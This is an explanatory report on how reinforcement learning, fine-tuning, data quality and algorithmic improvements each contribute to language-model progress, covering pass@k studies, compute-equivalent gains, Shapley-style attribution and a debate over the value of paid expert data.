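How much it matters whether a model copies worked solutions or practises with an answer key can depend on how hard the problems are. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) compares the two methods using a 1-billion-parameter model, built for the study and saved at many points during pre-training. Each saved copy received fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning with an answer key, or one followed by the other, all with the same questions. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone soon beat fine-tuning on first-attempt accuracy and matched the combination.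 On the harder MATH problems, it helped but never caught up with either alternative. An answer key can apparently replace worked solutions when problems are easy, but a model that rarely solves a problem may still need to see a worked solution.

The appendix to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with distillation, using the same questions and prompts for both. Reinforcement learning brought the larger improvement for every starting model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the comparison did not hold constant the amount of computing or training per question, because the distilled models were trained on only one teacher solution per question, in a single pass, while reinforcement learning lets a model make several attempts at each question.

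### Faster learning and higher ceilings

Short experiments can also pick the wrong winner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on comparisons, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems. They described each training run with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

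where C is the computing used so far, R(C) is the share of attempts at held-back problems that succeed, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two methods both start at 0.20, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and climbs halfway from its starting score to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first method leads by 0.35 to 0.28 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 0.52 to 0.48 after 16,000. A lab that stopped the comparison at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the method with the lower ceiling.

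Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested, such as the order of the tasks and the scaling of the advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A few raised the ceiling, including a correction for rounding errors. Labs often run one copy of the model to generate attempts and another to learn from them, and small rounding differences made the two copies assign different probabilities to the same token. Calculating the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with no new tasks.

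This may help explain why smaller studies find so little difference between methods. Xiaoyi Li's roughly 240 training runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, whereas Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from their curve fits because this made the fits more stable.

They also show that a lab can get further gains from tasks it already has. Their longer runs mostly made more passes through the same problems, and scores kept rising along the predicted curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Starting with a better model can help even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, reports that a much larger model in the same project overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

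### New ability or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Both scores are averaged over all the problems in a test.

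Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 16% | 99.7% |
| After | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

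Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The original models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and can even narrow them.

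Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got similar results with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |

With one attempt per problem, the original model solved about 12 of the 120 and the trained model about 24. With 256 attempts, each solved about 74.

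Lucky guesses inflate scores like these. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the AIME problems that the original model rarely solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was valid. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

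Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model beat the base model it started from, however many attempts each was given, and concluded that distillation can add new abilities. They may be right, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model and the reinforcement learning model came from different developers and were trained on different data.

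### Room to improve

It is hard to tell whether a model's ability is new without knowing what was in its pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated arithmetic stories. They could set the exact number of calculations in each story. They also counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out most lucky guesses.

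In pre-training, the models saw stories with 2 to 10 calculations. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable on stories of that length but did not raise pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on stories with 11 to 14 calculations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both at that length and on stories with 15 to 20 calculations, by up to 42 points. Training on stories far beyond the models' ability did not bring such gains.

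Reinforcement learning therefore added ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. This could explain why the studies conflict, since ordinary maths and programming problems are common in pre-training data. But the models were tiny and did only one kind of arithmetic, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a commercial model.

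The order of training seems to matter too. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the same questions raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised both. Perhaps fine-tuning had already taught the model the new solutions, and reinforcement learning then just made it produce them more often.

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning alone on tasks it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a few solutions from a stronger model. They gave the weaker model 256 attempts at each training problem and picked 20 problems that it rarely solved or narrowly failed to solve. The stronger model wrote solutions to these, and the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on them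 before reinforcement learning. They did this three times, using about 60 solutions in total.

Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the version with help raised it by 9.8. But some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. A DeepSeek reasoning model solved only 15.2% of the competition problems in MATH500 on the first attempt, while an older Qwen model that wasn't built for long reasoning solved 49.8%. If the test settings cut off long answers or rejected their format, some of the gain may come from models learning to finish their answers in the required format.

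Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at which of a model's word choices reinforcement learning had changed. They had the original model write each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of it.

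The remaining choices were much harder to imitate. A fixed rule for inserting "Wait", which the trained model often wrote before checking its work, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The training had apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which a fixed rule couldn't reproduce. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone. A developer may therefore be able to get most of the trained model's reliability while losing less variety, though running both models for every token takes a lot of compute.

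### What this means for human data

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, a lab may need only a few good tasks for each skill. This would fit the success of small curated sets such as LIMO and s1. Buying extra expert tasks would then add little, unless they covered skills that the existing ones didn't.

If reinforcement learning also builds abilities, a lab needs tasks at the edge of the model's competence in every field where it wants progress, and has to replace them as the model improves. That is a better argument for continued spending on experts, though it doesn't show that people must write the tasks.

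Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments suggest that pre-training also has to cover the basics of a field. They tested whether models could apply their arithmetic to stories with an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to teach this when the new setting was absent from the pre-training data or made up only 0.1% of it. It worked well when the share was 1%, even though those examples were very simple.

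If the same percentage applied to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, each unfamiliar field would need 100 billion tokens of basic material. Annotators couldn't write anywhere near that much, so it would have to come from existing text or from other models. The threshold may depend on the number of examples instead of their share of the data, in which case a large model would need far less.

Mid-training can also supply some of this preparation. With total computing held constant, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest stories. Using most of the computing for mid-training worked best on slightly unfamiliar stories, while using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest ones. A lab that bought more tasks and saw little benefit might therefore have needed to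 prepare its model better first.

Cai and colleagues' result suggests that labs should use experts more selectively. If about 60 solutions to well-chosen problems can help a model learn from tasks it always failed, labs should pay experts to solve those problems in particular. A lab training the world's best model has no stronger model to write the solutions, so it may need people, but perhaps not many.

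The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Even if reinforcement learning taught the second model no new kind of step, a customer would reasonably say that it can now do the job. Training that only improves reliability can therefore still matter, and the tasks used for it may still be worth the money.

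### Did OpenAI use one base model from o1 to GPT-5?

Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. If they are right, comparing these models makes the effects of post-training easier to see, because the pre-trained model stayed the same. But Kourabi and Patel are outside analysts, and OpenAI discloses little about how it builds its models, so the claim may be wrong for at least some of the models.

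If it is right, post-training as a whole accounts for most of OpenAI's gains during a period of very fast progress. That would be strong evidence that better models don't always need a new round of pre-training. This conclusion wouldn't apply equally to other labs, since Kourabi and Patel say that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained significantly from larger pre-training runs. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it.

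But a shared base model would not show which part of post-training produced the gains. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3 alone. OpenAI was also buying large amounts of expert data and hundreds of practice websites, and its training methods were probably improving. Kourabi and Patel also describe OpenAI feeding data from its various projects back into mid-training, so the later models may have entered reinforcement learning with skills that the original GPT-4o base lacked.

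OpenAI could separate some of these causes by training four copies of that base model with the same amount of computing. Two would use its 2024 tasks, one with 2024 methods and one with its current methods. The other two would use its current tasks, again with each set of methods. If the new tasks helped much more than the new methods, that would support the case for better data. To find out whether the data had to come from people, OpenAI would need a fifth copy trained on current tasks that no annotator had written or checked.

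## Dividing past gains among compute, data and algorithms

Even if OpenAI trained and tested its base model with every combination of old and new tasks and methods, it would still have to decide how much credit each change deserved. Researchers face the same problem with the progress of the past decade. They usually start by converting each improvement into an equivalent amount of computing.

### Compute-equivalent gain

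Suppose a developer keeps everything about a model's training the same except the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), and the model's score on some test follows this curve:

$$S(C) = 40 + 10\,\log_{10}\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)$$

Here C is the number of operations. The model scores 40 with 10²² operations, 50 with 10²³ and 60 with 10²⁴. The developer then finds a better training method that raises the score with 10²³ operations to 55. The old method would have needed about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to reach 55, or 3.2 times as many, so the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.2.

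The gain can depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write it as a function, f(C), such that the new way of training does as well with C/f(C) operations as the old way does with C. If the new way adds 5 points at every size, the gain is always 3.2. But suppose the new way scores 43 with 10²² operations and 67 with 10²⁴. The old way would need twice as many operations to reach 43 and five times as many to reach 67. The gain therefore grows from 2 to 5 with the size of the training run, even though the new way of training hasn't changed.

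Compute-equivalent gains put different kinds of improvement, such as a cleaner dataset and a new network design, on the same scale. They can't measure an improvement that the old training method couldn't match with any amount of compute. For example, a model trained only on text will never learn to read a photograph.

### Why "algorithmic" often means everything except compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers usually collect the release dates, test scores and training compute of many past models, then calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given score has fallen. They call this fall algorithmic progress, whatever caused it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term for gains from better algorithms, better data and better training techniques. If a lab paid doctors to write examples and its next model matched the previous model's score on a medical test with half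 the compute, the reduction would count as algorithmic progress, even if it came from the doctors' work.

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 64). The estimate assumes that all labs had equally good software at any one time. Labs with more compute may also have better software, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could change the estimate by almost a factor of ten.

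Small samples can give absurd estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At face value, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that the true rate, including post-training, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance of being between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over three years, that range compounds to a gain of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a 10-fold yearly gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks aren't very different in design.

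Ho thinks better data must explain part of this, especially because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. But some of the apparent saving may be uncounted compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who trains on a stronger model's answers can therefore look extremely efficient, partly because the stronger model's training supplied the knowledge.

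### Why a joint gain has no unique split

These invented scores show what happens when a developer changes both the data and the training method:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 30 | 35 |
| New data | 45 | 70 |

The two changes together add 40 points. The new data alone adds 15 and the new method alone adds 5, so the other 20 points appear only when the developer uses both. Statisticians call this an interaction. It might arise because the new data contains hard problems that a model can learn from only with the new method.

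If the developer changes the data first, the data adds 15 points and the method then adds 25. If the method comes first, it adds 5 and the data adds 35. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

$$\text{data} = \frac{(45-30)+(70-35)}{2} = 25 \qquad \text{method} = \frac{(35-30)+(70-45)}{2} = 15$$

This splits the interaction equally and gives the data 62.5% of the credit. Many people would consider that fair, but other splits are consistent with the same scores. Without the new data, the improvement would have been 5 points instead of 40, a loss of 87.5%, so the 62.5% share is not a prediction of what removing the data would do.

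The shares also depend on how many causes the researcher lists. Suppose the new data includes both human-made and synthetic items, and neither kind helps without the other. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes gives about 14.2 points each to the human-made and synthetic data, and 11.7 to the method. The method loses 3.3 points only because the researcher divided the data into two parts. Any claim that human data caused a certain percentage of progress depends on choices like these as well as on evidence.

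### Seven years of data and methods

Patel and Han's experiment filled in a much larger version of that table. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

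The comparison used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. How well each model predicted its own text was not a usable measure, because the texts differed. At the largest size, the newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain.

But the two gains didn't multiply. Their product is about 44, while Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Counting the data first gives it a factor of 12, or 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. Counting the recipes first leaves the data a factor of about 4, or 52%. The average is 72%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data mattered at least as much as recipes in these small models, but it doesn't establish a precise share.

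Patel and Han thought the gains were mostly independent. They modelled each score as the sum of one effect for the recipe and another for the data, and this explained 88% of the variation across the 49 combinations. But the same calculation on the invented scores above gives 89%, even though half of the improvement there comes from interaction, so an 88% fit doesn't rule out a large interaction between the oldest and newest versions. Patel and Han also trained only one model per combination for this calculation, so some of the unexplained 12% is chance.

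The ranking of the datasets also depends on the tests. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, medical papers and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patents probably don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions, but The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

The results may also not hold for leading models, which probably use at least a million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Heavy filtering would also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. The newer recipes, by contrast, may matter more for large models than they did in the experiment. Much research on network design has aimed to keep large training runs stable and within memory limits, which does little for a small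 model.

The 12-fold gain also comes mostly from better selection of web pages for pre-training, so it says nothing directly about expert-written or synthetic data.

### Millidge's broader claim about data

Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that an experiment of this kind would favour data. His main example compared two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are practically the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models.

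Millidge includes much more under "data" than Patel and Han tested. His category covers filtered web pages, synthetic text, answers from paid experts, and RL environments. He cites the large revenues of Scale and Surge as a sign of how much labs invest in data. But he attributes Qwen3's advantage largely to huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so his best example is stronger evidence for synthetic data than for paid annotators.

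Some of Qwen3's advantage may also be narrower than it looks. Millidge expects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If a developer replaces such posts with exam-style questions, the model's scores will rise faster than its general knowledge. Millidge based his argument on experience in the field and didn't measure the effect.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

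Ho and colleagues' results imply that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the algorithms behind this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. As in Patel and Han's experiment, combining the separate gains would overstate what the changes achieved together.

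Gundlach and colleagues then looked at changes that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the move in 2017 from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. LSTMs read text in order and keep a running summary. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Another such change was in how developers divided their compute between a larger network and more text. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan had favoured larger networks. In 2022, research on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase network size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small runs and much more in large ones.

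Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the large training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which leaves only about 2.6 for everything else. But the models they trained used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and they extended the curves to 10²³. Ho finds the general idea plausible but is wary of extrapolating so far.

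Data may have mattered more than this breakdown indicates, because Gundlach and colleagues left the quality of the text out of their total. They considered the available estimates, a factor of up to 3, too uncertain. They counted network designs, training settings and the balance between text and network size as algorithms. The Chinchilla correction is hard to classify, since it is a discovery about training that led developers to use more data.

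How much scale contributes to a lab's measured gain depends on how the lab measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a lab that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the lab instead tests its 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

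Davidson guesses that labs use the first method, and that it exaggerates their progress only slightly because they compare new models with recent ones. It exaggerates progress much more in studies that compare a 2023 model with a 2012 design, because training runs grew enormously in between.

### Better text or better use of it?

The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, provides another way to measure progress with the data held fixed. Contestants all use the same text to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that training methods for such models became about 1.6 times more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30 times in total. Some of the winning techniques probably work only for small models.

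Gundlach thinks that changes involving data since GPT-2 add roughly another factor of 10, for a total of 300. Data would then account for about 40% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But much of the factor of 10 comes from using text more sensibly. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same collection about ten times, while later versions were trained once on a larger collection. Later versions also had a better balance between network size and amount of text.

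Gundlach guesses that the quality of the text alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4, or 12–24% of the total. He therefore doubts that most progress comes from improvements in data, although he finds the idea more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath. All of these shares are very rough because the details of GPT-2's training are uncertain.

Steven Byrnes reached a larger figure for data from a similar comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model called nanochat, which costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, or roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

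| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Excluding hardware, data accounts for about 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes offers these numbers only as a plausible explanation of the total. He says he has no experience training language models, and he didn't run an experiment to separate the causes. The better data is a selection of educational web pages, so the factor of 8 doesn't include any work by annotators.

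Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the larger system uses only 40% of its capacity instead of the usual 60%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The lab could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the engineers' work twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put algorithmic gains as high as about 4 times a year.

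Apart from efficiency gains, Byrnes lists changes that make longer texts practical and changes that are hard to measure as efficiency gains, such as training on human preferences and teaching models to reason at length. He counts paid expert work as data and argues that it must improve the best models, because companies wouldn't otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. This spending is reasonable evidence that labs expect a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

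### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released some of the evidence that outside researchers had lacked. Pachocki (2026) published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. These losses measure how well each model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded with the same figures for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

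Kaplan wrote that recent algorithmic progress had been so fast that it dominated the growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that these figures include post-training. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish also credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

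Kaplan's statement is strong evidence that larger training runs can't explain most of Anthropic's recent progress. It is much weaker evidence about data, because he seems to be comparing training compute with everything else. Better web text, synthetic problems and tasks bought from Mercor would then all count as algorithmic progress, so his statement is compatible with Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really data progress.

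The low totals also leave out much of the compute behind each model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A lab might use 10²⁵ operations to train a model after using ten times as many to work out how to train it.

Kaplan's comparison also shows how much models can improve after pre-training. This table sets their losses beside their scores on an index that Anthropic calculates from many tests:

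| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different texts, so their losses can't be compared with each other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the test settings behind the index also differed. Within each company, though, index scores did not consistently rise as loss fell. At OpenAI, the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed, and GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 despite a much lower loss.

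The nearly equal losses fit Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. They suggest that post-training produced most of the improvement. But o1 and o3 also reason for much longer before answering, and the losses can't show which part of post-training mattered most.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pre-training losses had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Expert-written rubrics and RL environments can't directly explain this, because labs mostly use them after OpenAI measures the loss. OpenAI also measures the loss on its own code, so training on more text that resembles that code could lower the loss without improving other skills as much. According to Radar Digital, improvement on broader measures of capability hasn't sped up as much.

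### Where annotators' work disappears

Much of the disagreement between these estimates comes from what each one includes:

| Estimate | What counts as an algorithm or recipe | Where paid annotators' work falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Any gain that the size of the network and the amount of text don't explain | Mixed in with algorithms, if it affected pre-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Network design, training settings, balance between text and network size | Left out |
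| Patel and Han | Network design and training settings | Left out |
| Millidge | Network design and training methods | Under data, with web filtering and synthetic text |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms, with software optimisations listed separately | Under data, with no estimate of its size |
| Kaplan | Apparently everything except training compute | Mixed in with algorithms |

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for annotators' contribution. Those that measure data carefully don't cover paid expert work, and the broader ones combine its effect with several other causes.

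Most annotators work on post-training data, but researchers have hardly measured the efficiency of post-training. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, they need to know how much compute each model used at that stage, which labs rarely publish. Ho's review lists only three estimates. The first two are usually 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques, and roughly 10 times for early reasoning models on science and maths tests. The third is an informal figure from Anthropic of 3 times a year, which the company didn't explain. None of these estimates separates the effect of the training method from that of the tasks.

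Pre-training estimates may miss a growing part of progress for the same reason. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that overall algorithmic progress was about 4.5x a year on useful tasks such as programming. He thought the gain in pre-training loss alone was somewhat below 3x a year, partly because labs had shifted attention to reinforcement learning and better data, which can improve a model's work much more than its ability to predict text.

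Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* comes closest to isolating the effect of labs' spending on data. He thinks one main component accounts for perhaps 60–80% of progress, and he lists higher data spending and larger training runs as contributors outside it. That would leave 20–40% for the two together, and paid annotation would account for only part of the share due to data spending. The estimate is an informed guess, and it depends on treating buying more data as a separate cause from research into which data to use.

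## Would progress slow if labs bought less human data?

Another way to judge annotators' importance is to ask how much progress would slow if labs spent much less on human-made data and changed nothing else. Patel and Greenblatt debated this in August 2026, and Greenblatt later roughly estimated the slowdown he would expect.

### Patel's case

Patel (2025) had made part of his argument the previous winter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He quotes a passage from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* in which Millidge compares this with expert systems, an older kind of AI in which experts' rules were written directly into code. Labs now pay experts for worked examples, which models learn to imitate.

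Patel infers from these purchases that labs expect their models to keep generalising poorly, and so to need separate training for each valuable skill. If a lab thought its models would soon learn on the job, as a new employee does, it would have little reason to teach them PowerPoint in advance. The models wouldn't need PowerPoint to automate AI research either.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that people make a hundred such judgements a day, so building a training pipeline for each one would cost more than it saved.

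Even if models could learn quickly on the job, labs might still buy data to teach them Excel once during training, because it would be wasteful for every copy to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. On Substack, willdepue similarly argues that our ability to collect data about the economy will limit how fast we can automate it. A reader who talks to companies adopting Claude replied that these companies can hardly describe their own workflows.

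In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that models have improved mainly through more and better data, and through the compute used to develop those data. He doubts that models learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. His claim about data includes synthetic data, so it could be true even if annotators contributed little.

He made the narrower claim about experts in *Ryan Greenblatt*. This table sets the main steps of his argument beside Greenblatt's replies:

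| Patel | Greenblatt |
|---|---|
| Labs have bought expert judgement on a vast scale | They spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute |
| Models got so good at coding largely because experts' judgement went into the training data | Coding environments improved mainly through research and AI labour |
| Labs pay very high prices for expert data, so it must matter a lot | By that standard, compute and staff matter much more |
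| Skills without such data will lag behind | Abilities carry over from one field to another |

Coding is weaker evidence for Patel's argument than it looks. Labs have also concentrated research and computing power on coding, because it is lucrative and its results are easy to check, so it might have improved fastest even without much expert data.

### What Google got from Mechanize

As evidence of high prices, Patel cited a news report that Google was paying "close to $2 billion" for Mechanize, whose founders made the case for expensive tasks. Other accounts of the same report gave a lower figure and described the talks as ongoing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Google would pay about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Dina (2026), in *Google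 may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, put the figure at more than $1.5 billion.

The hiring went ahead. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and that more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly joined too. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The article mentions the $1.5 billion under discussion but doesn't give a final price.

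Even if Google paid the full $1.5 billion, it probably wasn't paying mainly for expert labour. At $1,000 each, that would buy 1.5 million tasks, far more than 35 people could write by hand. A non-exclusive licence also leaves Mechanize free to sell the same technology to Google's competitors. Google seems to have wanted people who know how to build good environments, and the engineers who moved to Google work mostly on mid-training. Greenblatt would probably count much of this as research.

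The price may also have been higher because Google's coding agents had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, investors had valued Mechanize at only $500 million. Patel was one of those investors, according to SiliconANGLE, so he had a financial interest in the company he was using as evidence.

### Buying data and learning how to make it

Greenblatt disagrees with Patel mainly about why RL environments have improved so much since 2024. He credits research and AI labour more than the hiring of experts.

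Suppose a lab spends $10 million a year on tasks, and its researchers discover that the model learns almost nothing from half of them. They tell the supplier what to write instead. For the same $10 million, the lab then gets almost twice as many useful tasks. The improvement comes from research on data, even though people wrote every task.

This fits much of the evidence on programming tasks, where automatic cleaning and filtering improved the trained model even though it left fewer tasks. But research and purchasing are harder to separate in practice. Mechanize's engineers presumably learned to build good environments partly by making them for paying customers. Reflection paid experts to review its automatic checks, then used what they found to improve them. A lab that bought much less human work might therefore be slower to learn how to do without it.

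Greenblatt also thinks most labelling requires generally decent judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. If so, models can take over more of it as their judgement improves. Rezaei and colleagues' rubric experiments offer some support, since human-written rubrics beat model-generated ones by about as much on everyday prompts as on science and maths. Foody, whose company sells expert work, argues the opposite for the strongest models. He says a model can't reliably list the criteria for its own mistakes.

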